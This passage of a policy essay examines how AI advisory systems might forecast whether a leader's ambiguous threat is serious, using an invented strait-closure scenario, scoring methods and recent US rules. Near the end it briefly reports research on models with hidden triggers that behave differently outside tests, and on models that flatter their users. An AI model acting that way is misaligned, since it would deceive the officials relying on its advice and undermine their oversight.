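The United States was the main sender in about 48 percent of the cases, and Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that their search methods were more likely to find American cases. For questions about European sanctions, the University of Konstanz's *EUSANCT* dataset may be a better starting point. It covers 325 sanctions that the European Union, the United States or the United Nations threatened or imposed between 1989 and 2015.

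### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past statements used to calculate the base rate. The sanctions data suggest that governments carry out somewhat more than half of their threats, but for President Trump's tariff threats the figure was about a quarter. Neither figure would be a sensible starting point for judging a threat to close a strait. The class should contain statements about the same kind of action, made by speakers who had the authority and the means to carry it out. Sadat's early deadlines were a poor guide to what he would do in 1973 because he lacked the means to act on them when he set them.

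One campaign can also account for a large share of a class of cases. Between 2000 and 2005 the United States threatened many countries with sanctions unless they exempted Americans from prosecution at the International Criminal Court. These threats make up 71 of the 186 non-trade cases from those years. An analyst who used those cases to forecast sanctions over a border dispute would partly be measuring American policy towards the court.

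Often a remark could reasonably fit either of two reference classes. In the invented archive of threats to close a waterway, the base rate is 8 percent overall. After an adjustment for small samples, it is 26 percent for threats that named a date and 3 percent for the rest. The president said "by Friday", but also "maybe" and "could", so the remark might belong in either group. The system should run the calculation with both figures and show the reader how much the result changes.

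### One reading from start to finish

Suppose four things happen after the president's remark on Monday. The table shows how often each would happen if a closure followed and how often if none did. The system divides the first figure by the second and multiplies its odds of a closure by the result. All the figures are illustrative.

| Evidence | If the strait closes | If it stays open | Ratio | Starting at 3% | Starting at 8% | Starting at 26% |
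|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday: the defence minister repeats the threat in parliament | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 7% | 18% | 47% |
| Wednesday: the embassy delivers it privately, with details | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 10% | 25% | 57% |
| Thursday morning: the warships are still in port | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 5% | 13% | 37% |
| Thursday afternoon: the president's state oil company pays to reroute its own tankers | 25% | 5% | 5 | 20% | 42% | 75% |

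In the middle column, a probability of 8 percent means odds of 8 to 92, or 0.087. Multiplying them by 2.5 for the minister's speech gives 0.217. Dividing 0.217 by 1.217 converts the odds to a probability of 18 percent. The later rows work the same way.

Because the question is about an event, a ministry with a good archive could estimate these ratios without knowing who had been sincere. It would count how often ministers repeated such threats before a closure and how often they did so when nothing happened.

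In the first row, it matters who is speaking. A defence minister would have to organise the closure and has something to lose by promising one that never comes. A press officer who repeated the president's words would only be doing a routine job, so the ratio would be close to 1.

The private message gets a ratio of only 1.5 because it isn't independent of the minister's speech. Once a government has decided to make the threat, its embassy will probably repeat it in private, whether or not a closure is coming. A system that treated the message as independent evidence, with a ratio of 3, would put the probability of a closure at 59 percent instead of 42.

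The ships in port would be weak evidence against a closure if the president could close the strait with missiles on shore. The rerouted tankers raise the estimated probability of a closure most, because the president's country is paying for a precaution it would not need if the strait stayed open.

The system should therefore report a probability of about 40 percent, and add that figures between 20 and 75 percent are defensible. Moving from one extreme starting point to the other changes the odds by a factor of 11, more than any single piece of evidence in the table does. To narrow the range, the ministry would do better to improve its archive than to collect more news reports about the remark.

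### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a forecast with several possible outcomes, it adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the result, counting the outcome that occurred as 1 and the others as 0. With three outcomes, the score runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

To score the labels "joke", "trial balloon" and "commitment", a ministry has to tie each one to something it can observe. It might wait 90 days, then record the statement as a joke if no official pursued the idea, a trial balloon if officials pursued it but the government didn't act, and a commitment if the government acted. These outcomes are only stand-ins for what the leader intended.

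Suppose a system gives a statement a 0.6 probability of being a joke, 0.3 of being a trial balloon and 0.1 of being a commitment, and the government then acts on it. The system's score is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.9² = 1.26. A second system that gave probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 scores 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.54. The second system's lower score is much better, but one statement isn't enough to show which system is better overall. If 100 similar statements turn out to be 60 jokes, 30 trial balloons and 10 commitments, and each system gives the same forecast every time, the first averages 0.54 and the second 0.72.

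The first system also has a better average score despite doing worse on the ten statements that mattered most, because the Brier score gives the same weight to an error about a war as to an error about a joke.

Good calibration can hide the same weakness. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 threats a 5 percent chance of being carried out, and leaders carry out 50, so the system is perfectly calibrated. Of these threats, 950 concern trade and 50 are military. Leaders carry out 36 of the trade threats and 14 of the military ones, so the true rate for military threats is 28 percent, not 5. Giving each group its correct rate would improve the average score by only about 6 percent, so someone comparing averages might not think the change worth making.

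EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

A ministry should therefore score grave statements separately, even though it will have few of them. It can't easily enlarge the sample by testing a language model on old crises, because the model's training data probably includes how they ended.

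### How well calibrated officials are

Human judgement sets a low standard for an advisory system to beat. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 judgements in which 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. When they said 90 percent, the statements were true 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

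Two thirds of the officials whose scores Friedman reports would have done better by answering "50 percent" to every question. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled out that advantage. Reading for two minutes about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274 (on the two-outcome version, where answering "50 percent" scores 0.25).

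The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were given. Friedman asked some of them a question and others its exact opposite. The two average probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110. A minister who asks "Will they close the strait?" may therefore get a higher estimate of closure than one who asks "Will they keep it open?"

These were quick answers to a survey, and careful analysis may be better. Friedman cites a study in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the forecasts were not confident enough. His advice to treat an unlikely outcome as closer to 40 percent than to 10 also needs care with rare events. A ministry that raised every 8 percent threat to 40 would spend most of its time on false alarms. An overconfident estimate should move towards the base rate,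 which may be far from 50 percent.

### How well AI systems forecast

AI systems now forecast ordinary world events about as well as the best people. In spring 2026, superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, were still clearly ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave them a Brier score of 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI (lower is better), on questions taken from prediction platforms. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, so it had an interest in the comparison. By July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*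 (2026).

In the latest comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams had been 20 points.

We can be less sure that this skill extends to ambiguous remarks. For the superforecasters, the July comparison relies on forecasts from 2024, which the institute extrapolated to newer questions. Many of the questions also came with a market price that already summed up other people's judgement. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price they were given. A ministry reading a secret cable usually has no such price.

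Advisory work also depends on conditional questions, such as how likely a closure is if the neighbour protests and how likely if it stays silent. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts were unwilling to guess how they now compare with an average smart person. He adds that the strongest forecasters are usually specialised systems, with general models about six months behind, so a ministry can't assume that its staff's chatbot performs as well as a tournament winner.

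Alexander also warns about developments without precedent. Top human and AI forecasters do well in other fields but have underestimated AI progress year after year. A system's good record of forecasting elections and prices is therefore limited evidence that it can predict a leader who does something no predecessor has done.

### What "likely" means

A well-calibrated forecast can still mislead if its readers misunderstand the words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to put numbers on 11 expressions of likelihood and compared the answers with earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent for the models and 37 percent for people. People also disagree about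 this word, and their answers cluster near zero and near 50 percent. If an analyst writes "a closure is possible" to mean that nobody can rule it out, a model may take it as an even chance.

A model's prior judgment of a statement can also affect how it interprets words such as "likely". Petridis and colleagues cite work by Catarina Belem and others which found that models assign the same expression a higher probability when they judge the statement it describes to be true. Suppose a system already judges that the president tends to bluff, and it reads a cable calling a closure "likely". It may take "likely" to mean 50 percent when the diplomat meant 75, then lower its estimate again because of the president's record, counting the same doubt twice.

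The words that models use to express confidence raise a similar problem. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, assigned 115 such expressions the values that people attach to them and tested whether these predicted when models were right. They often did to some extent, but on one set of mathematics problems they predicted GPT-4o's mistakes worse than chance. The remedy is to calculate from a model's own record how often it is right when it uses each expression. The main tests used older models, but this remedy would work for newer ones too.

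Intelligence services have tried to fix the meanings of probability terms such as "likely" by setting official scales. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the British one is the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

| American term | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
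| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The 42 percent estimate for the strait is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. A minister might find the first phrase reassuring and the second alarming. The starting estimate of 8 percent has no British term because it falls in a gap between two steps of the British scale. An advisory system should always print the number beside the word.

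A standard vocabulary doesn't prevent overconfidence either. Some of the officials in Friedman's study answered using terms from a similar American list, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time.

The American directive also requires analysts to distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in that estimate, given the quality of the evidence, and not to put both in the same sentence. For the strait, the system could write: "The chance of a closure by Friday is about 40 percent. Confidence in this estimate is low, because the base rate comes from only a few cases." A reader who saw only "low confidence" might conclude that a closure was improbable.

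### Requirements that a ministry can test

The ministry can check a system's ranges once it has enough of them. If the system estimates a 20 to 40 percent chance that leaders will act on each of 50 statements, it passes if they act on roughly 10 to 20 of them. A system could pass this test by giving very wide ranges, so the ministry should also check whether its central estimates score better than the base rate.

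An advisory system should give each rival reading a probability that doesn't depend on how the question is worded. The ministry can test this by asking in one session how likely the strait is to close by Friday, and in another how likely it is to stay open through Friday. If the two probabilities add up to 110 percent, the system has the same bias as Friedman's officials. The estimate should also stay the same when a question assumes one reading, as when the prime minister asks why the president is bluffing.

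The system should state in advance what evidence would change its estimate, and by how much. In the worked example, the warships' departure would replace a ratio of 0.44 with one of 6 and raise the estimate from 42 to about 90 percent. If the ships sail and the system explains that away and stays near 42 percent, it is repeating the mistake Israeli intelligence officers made in 1973 about the troops at the canal.

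An advisory system should show disagreement to the person who decides. A ministry could test this with a file modelled on the Israeli case, in which five of six analysts expect war but the official summary gives it a low chance. The system's answer should include the five analysts' view. It should also show how much its own answers vary when officials repeat the question, though several runs of one model are not independent opinions. Adding more forecasters can also make a combined forecast worse. In the summer 2026 tournament, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points per question behind the professionals, while the ten best nearly matched them. The system should therefore present dissenting views with the past record of whoever holds them.

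Sometimes the system should give no estimate, for example when it has only a headline, a translation without the original, or no comparable cases. The ministry can test this by mixing in remarks without their context and counting how often the system still gives a precise figure. The ministry should also compare how often the system abstains on grave and routine statements, because a system that declined to answer every hard question about war could still have an excellent average score. When the system abstains, it should say what information it would need to answer, such as the full recording of the president's remark.

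## What an advisory system should recommend while the meaning is unclear

What the neighbour's prime minister should do depends not only on the forecast that the strait has about a 40 percent chance of closing, but also on how much a closure would hurt, what it would cost to prepare, and whether preparing would make a clash more likely. A government can sensibly prepare for something it doesn't expect to happen, or hold back from some steps even when it is worried.

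### The action threshold

Suppose an unexpected closure would cost the neighbour 50, and filling its fuel reserves beforehand would cost 1 and prevent that loss (these figures, like the others for the strait, are invented). Preparing is worth it if the probability of a closure is above 2 percent, since 2 percent of 50 is 1. At the overall base rate of 8 percent, doing nothing has an expected cost of 4. The ministry should start buying fuel on Monday, even though it thinks the strait will probably stay open.

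Some precautions can themselves cause harm. Suppose the neighbour instead sends coast guard ships to escort its tankers. This also costs 1 and would keep the fuel coming, but the escorts might collide with the president's patrol boats or exchange fire with them. If that adds three percentage points to the chance of losing 50, the expected loss rises by 1.5. Adding the 1 for sending the escorts gives 2.5, so they are worth sending only above 5 percent.

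In general, the threshold is the cost of the step divided by the loss it prevents, plus the risk that the step adds. If a step would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles, to 4 percent for the fuel and 10 percent for the escorts.

This shows which disagreements matter. The starting estimate for the strait was 3, 8 or 26 percent, depending on the reference class. Buying fuel makes sense at all three, so that decision doesn't require agreement on the reference class. Escorts make sense at 8 and 26 percent but not at 3, so the reference class is worth settling before deciding on them.

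The added risk is the least certain number in the calculation. A ministry can look up the price of fuel, but it probably has no record of how often escorts have provoked a clash with a leader who was only joking. If the escorts added ten points instead of three, their threshold would be 12 percent.

When the possible loss is very large, the cost of a precaution hardly affects whether it is worth taking. If the loss is 100,000 instead of 50, a step that costs 1 and adds no risk is worth taking when the chance of the loss it would prevent is above 0.001 percent, and almost any alarming remark would meet that threshold. But if the step itself adds even a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, the threshold becomes about a hundred times as high. In a nuclear crisis, an adviser should therefore mainly compare the risk that a step removes with the risk it adds. Perroots made a judgement of this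 kind in 1983, when he advised against raising American readiness in response to the Soviet alert.

### How a precaution becomes part of the crisis

In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (June 2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua traces the added risk to governments acting while an event's meaning is still unclear. They do this because they often need less confidence to respond to an event than to interpret it. For example, China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai's inauguration, could have been political messaging, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war.

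A government facing such an exercise may deploy some forces, increase surveillance and consult its allies. Each step is prudent, but the other side may see them as preparations for escalation, a search for targets and a coalition forming against it. The first government then has to interpret a reaction that it partly caused.

AI could make this worse because software can flag unusual activity and list possible responses in seconds, while leaders still need time to compare explanations and talk to allies. RSIS gives no count of how often precautions have backfired, and Phua accepts that past false alarms don't show that AI will produce similar crises.

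An advisory system will get this wrong if its data cover only what the other side does. In the earlier example, seeing the president's ships leave multiplied the odds of a serious threat by 6, because bluffers seldom sent them. Suppose instead that the neighbour's escorts sail first. A bluffing president might send warships in reply 50 percent of the time, and a serious one 80 percent of the time, so seeing them leave would multiply the odds by only 1.6. Starting from an estimate of 20 percent, a system that still used 6 would report 60 percent instead of 29. The foreign ministry's system therefore needs to know what its own navy is doing, which the navy may prefer to keep secret.

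### Ranking the responses

Phua proposes asking four questions before acting on a warning. Can others see the response? Can the government reverse it if the assessment changes? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it limit later options before anyone understands the situation better?

The table applies these questions to the strait. The last column is a suggestion, and a ministry with different costs would set different thresholds.

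| Response | Who sees it | Can the neighbour undo it? | Evidence it should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the president's staff what the remark meant | A few officials | Mostly, though a formal "yes" would be hard for the president to withdraw | A recording or reliable transcript of the remark |
| Send a private message about the trawlers and the strait | A few officials, unless it leaks | No, but either side can deny it | A real chance that the president is serious, above about 2 percent |
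| Collect more information | Nobody, if staff use records and satellites; the president's navy, if patrol aircraft fly closer | Yes | None for records; for aircraft, the same as for a visible precaution |
| Take a reversible precaution, such as filling fuel reserves | Fuel traders, and perhaps the president | Yes, at a small loss | Above 2 percent if it is quiet, above 5 percent if it is visible and adds risk |
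| Announce publicly what the neighbour will do if the strait closes | Everyone | Only by backing down in public | A repeated threat from someone who could carry it out |
| Send warships | Everyone | The ships can return, but nobody can undo a clash | Physical preparations by the other side, and a probability above about 35 percent |

The last figure assumes that sending warships costs 10 and adds 15 percentage points to the risk. On Thursday afternoon the estimate for the strait was 42 percent, which is above the threshold, but the president's warships were still in port. If the neighbour's ships could reach the strait within hours, the neighbour should wait, because the estimate would rise to about 90 percent if the president's fleet left port and fall if it stayed. If the neighbour had to choose at once, it would have to rely on the 42 percent, however uncertain that figure is.

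A threat that looks like a trial balloon is an exception to this order, because silence may encourage the leader to go ahead. The neighbour can object publicly and early by repeating a position it already holds, such as that ships of all countries may use the strait. That way, the neighbour makes no new promise that it might later have to break. The announcement in the table goes further, because it commits the neighbour to a response.

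Experienced officials seem to prefer milder steps at first. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They represented a country whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The players disagreed about whether the rival's first moves were hostile, but they wanted diplomatic contact and more surveillance. Some wanted to call publicly for calm, while others preferred to warn the rival's elites privately. They thought the extra surveillance was essential, even though they realised the rival's automated warning systems might mistake it for escalation.

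The organisers scripted the rival to escalate whatever the players did, so the games show what officials prefer but not whether it works. CSIS also varied what the players knew about the rival's AI and found no significant effect on their first responses. With only 29 players, however, the games could have missed a small or moderate effect. They also didn't test what happens when the players themselves take advice from AI.

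Even a reversible precaution can become permanent if no one reverses it, so the system should recommend an end date for each one and specify what evidence would justify extending it. If the strait is still open on Saturday and the president has dropped the subject, the escorts should withdraw without a new debate.

### Objections to caution

A cautious government can prepare without rewarding a bluff. Filling its fuel reserves gives the president nothing and weakens the next threat. Releasing the trawlers would be a reward, and meeting the threshold for precautions isn't enough to justify it. Rerouting tankers falls in between, because it visibly hurts the neighbour.

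However, the cost of even harmless precautions adds up. Suppose the president makes 100 threats and carries out three. Preparing for all of them costs 100 in total and prevents losses of 150, so it is worth doing, but 97 times the neighbour's government will appear to have wasted its money, and eventually its finance minister will object. The danger is that the government then hesitates when the threat is real, as Israel did in October 1973, partly because its alert that spring had been costly. A permanent fuel reserve avoids part of this problem because the neighbour pays for most of it once, but no country can keep its army permanently mobilised.

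Delay can also be fatal, as Phua concedes. A system can reduce this danger by working out the latest time at which each step would still be effective. More information is worth waiting for only if it might change what the government does. If the tankers need two days to take another route, the neighbour has to decide on Wednesday to be safe by Friday. The estimate on Wednesday was 25 percent, far above the 5 percent threshold for a visible precaution. Thursday morning's news would have lowered it to 13 percent, still above the threshold, so waiting for that news would not have changed the decision.

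This method fails if the government is wrong about how much warning it will get. Elazar counted on enough notice for an orderly call-up of reserves but didn't get it. A missile strike may leave no time for advice, so governments have to choose their precautions against one before a crisis begins.

An advisory system can be unsure what a remark meant and still give definite advice. When a minister asks about the strait, it can recommend buying the fuel today, having the embassy ask what the president meant, keeping the warships in port unless the president's fleet sails, and reviewing these decisions at noon on Wednesday. Critics could complain that a system that always hedges is useless, and a minister who received only six possible readings would have some reason to be annoyed. A ministry can test for empty hedging by checking whether the advice changes when the evidence does.

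Definite advice also has a problem, because it depends on how much the government thinks it could lose. Suppose a minister values the loss from a closure at 15 instead of 50. The threshold for buying fuel rises to about 7 percent and the one for escorts to about 10. If the estimate is 8 percent, the system switches from recommending escorts to advising against them, although nobody has learned anything new about the president. The system should show the loss values it assumes beside its recommendation, and elected leaders should set them.

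The hardest objection to answer is that leaders will tailor their statements to the software once they know how it works. In the invented archive, leaders carried out 30 percent of the threats that named a date, because few bluffers named one. If leaders learn that naming a date triggers preparations, more bluffers will do it. If half of bluffers named a date instead of 15 percent, the share of dated threats carried out would fall to about 12 percent. A leader planning a surprise attack could instead make every statement sound routine.

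The best defence is to rely on evidence that is hard to fake, and to recalculate the ratios from recent cases. A ministry can also keep its weights secret, but then outsiders can't check them. Some governments will still put great effort into deception, as Egypt did with its military exercise in 1973.

An opponent might also tamper with the software. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the think tank IAPS, warns of corrupted training data and of models that behave normally in tests but behave differently when a particular trigger appears. According to research the memo cites, such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures. In principle, the trigger could be a phrase in a president's speech.

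### Deference to machines

Advice can also steer officials who believe they are deciding freely. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision-support systems shape the choice before a person sees it. If the software offers the prime minister three ways to deploy ships, nobody may think of telephoning the president. An advisory system should therefore always list the mildest workable response.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe several ways human control can weaken. Officials check a model's answers less under time pressure, accept those that match their expectations and gradually leave the reasoning to the model. As they defer more, they may lose the skill to judge cases themselves. Models that tell users what they want to hear add to the problem. The memo doesn't measure how common these risks are among officials.

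A system that tends to agree with its user provides much weaker evidence than it seems to. Suppose the prime minister is 60 percent sure that the president is bluffing. The system agrees 90 percent of the time when the president is bluffing, but also 70 percent of the time when the president is serious. Its agreement should raise the prime minister's confidence only to 66 percent. If the prime minister thinks the system agrees just 10 percent of the time when the president is serious, the same answer will raise the prime minister's confidence to 93 percent.

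Officials can avoid being swayed by the system's estimates by writing down their own first. If a desk officer writes 20 percent and the system then reports 60, someone has to find out why. An officer who sees the 60 first may write 55, which would hide a disagreement worth investigating.

In a 2023 brief, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, advised militaries to use AI for narrow questions that suit it and to leave problems such as interpreting an adversary's intent to human judgement. It also recommended that senior decision-makers take part in testing so that they learn to recognise failures.

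This advice is warranted because past crises provide few reliable labels of what leaders intended, and language models have often escalated in simulated crises. Zatsepina adds that an AI system can work exactly as designed and still misread a signal, because countries understand deterrence differently. Much of the record of past nuclear crises is also secret, and the output of a model trained on the public part may not show what is missing.

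But people misread signals too. Acheson and his colleagues misjudged China despite thinking carefully about it, and Israeli officers misjudged Egypt after studying it for years. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* notes that humans tend to see intention where there is none. Since CSET wrote its brief, AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Zatsepina also cites researchers who think AI could help leaders understand an adversary's motives and consider more scenarios. She doubts this would work without transparent software and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have.

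CSET's division of labour is also hard to apply strictly, because a forecast that the strait will close already includes a guess about what the president wants. In a workable version, the system would estimate the chance of the event and set out the rival readings. A named official would then judge the president's intent and sign that judgement, and the leaders would choose the response. The ministry should score both the officials' and the system's forecasts of events. If the system forecasts clearly better than the officials after grave and ambiguous statements over several years, the ministry would have reason to give its readings more weight.

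Keeping people visibly in charge may also matter to the other side. A Just Security essay describes research in which national security experts were less forgiving of an accidental attack by an AI-directed system than of a human mistake. That research concerned lethal errors, and a mistaken diplomatic note may provoke less anger. Still, the essay reasonably argues that more military automation will require more human contact between diplomats, who can explain what their governments did not intend.

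### Rules on advisory systems

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates it to November 2012 and its latest known update to January 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that it applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not to systems that analyse intelligence or rank courses of action. Officials assumed that those systems preserve human judgement because a person still gives the order.

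The memo proposes closing this gap by extending the directive. A named person would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended lethal force, operators would review every target, and the systems would keep readable records of their reasoning. Most of this concerns targeting, so much of the proposal would not apply to software that advises a president on whether a threat is a bluff, even though that advice might influence a decision about war more than any target list. The requirement for readable records would be the most useful part to extend to such software.

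On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires national security agencies to test their AI systems and ensure that they are reliable and controllable, which is broad enough to cover advisory systems. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties when they use AI, and for avoiding ideological bias, but it doesn't mention misjudging a foreign leader.

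Another provision bars companies from materially changing an AI system that the military depends on unless the government knows about and approves the change. This could prevent an unannounced update from altering how an advisory system interprets threats. But a company that discovered a fault would also need approval before making a major correction.

A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to ask the defence secretary how the new directive would deal with targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. Gallego also warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate systems the Pentagon had adopted in haste. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. Even that definition would exclude software that interprets speeches.

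The 90 days ended on 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending, and public reporting does not establish whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The same deadline applied to a policy on AI in national security systems and to a classified annex, so officials may already be working under rules that outsiders cannot read.

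Congress may add stricter rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which would require human supervision, a way to stop the system, records of how it selected targets, and a central collection of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

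*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the measure, but only the committee had approved the Senate's. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the measure by its Senate bill number. The ban on launch decisions would not stop an advisory system from telling a president that an attack was coming, and that warning could influence the decision almost as much.

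Existing rules also need people to enforce them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in October that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten posts as of February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) adds that 29 of its 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April, and that a council meant to guide the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that officials told the auditors AI projects did not always follow the department's guidelines closely. According to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), experts have since urged the Pentagon to publish more about its AI organisation,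 which it renamed on Trump's orders.

Purchasing rules may have more immediate effects. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which weakens a company's ability to forbid uses it considers unsafe. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that in October the Pentagon issued purchasing guidance to support Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI. A buyer who wanted a truth-seeking model could require the supplier to show how often its model changes its assessment of a threat to agree with the user.

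Diplomatic systems fall under a different mix of rules. Trump's memorandum is addressed to the secretary of state as well as the military and intelligence agencies, and it covers any agency that uses national security systems. The White House budget office issues separate guidance for ordinary government software. Intelligence analysts also have their directive on expressing probability and confidence. None of these published rules specifically governs how software should interpret a foreign leader's words.

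A foreign ministry can adopt the most useful parts of the Senate draft without waiting for a law. It can record the question an official asked, the official's own estimate, the system's answer and the decision. It should also record near misses, such as when the system classified a joke as a commitment and an official caught the mistake before anyone acted. Otherwise, the ministry would remember only the errors that reached the minister and think the system more reliable than it is.
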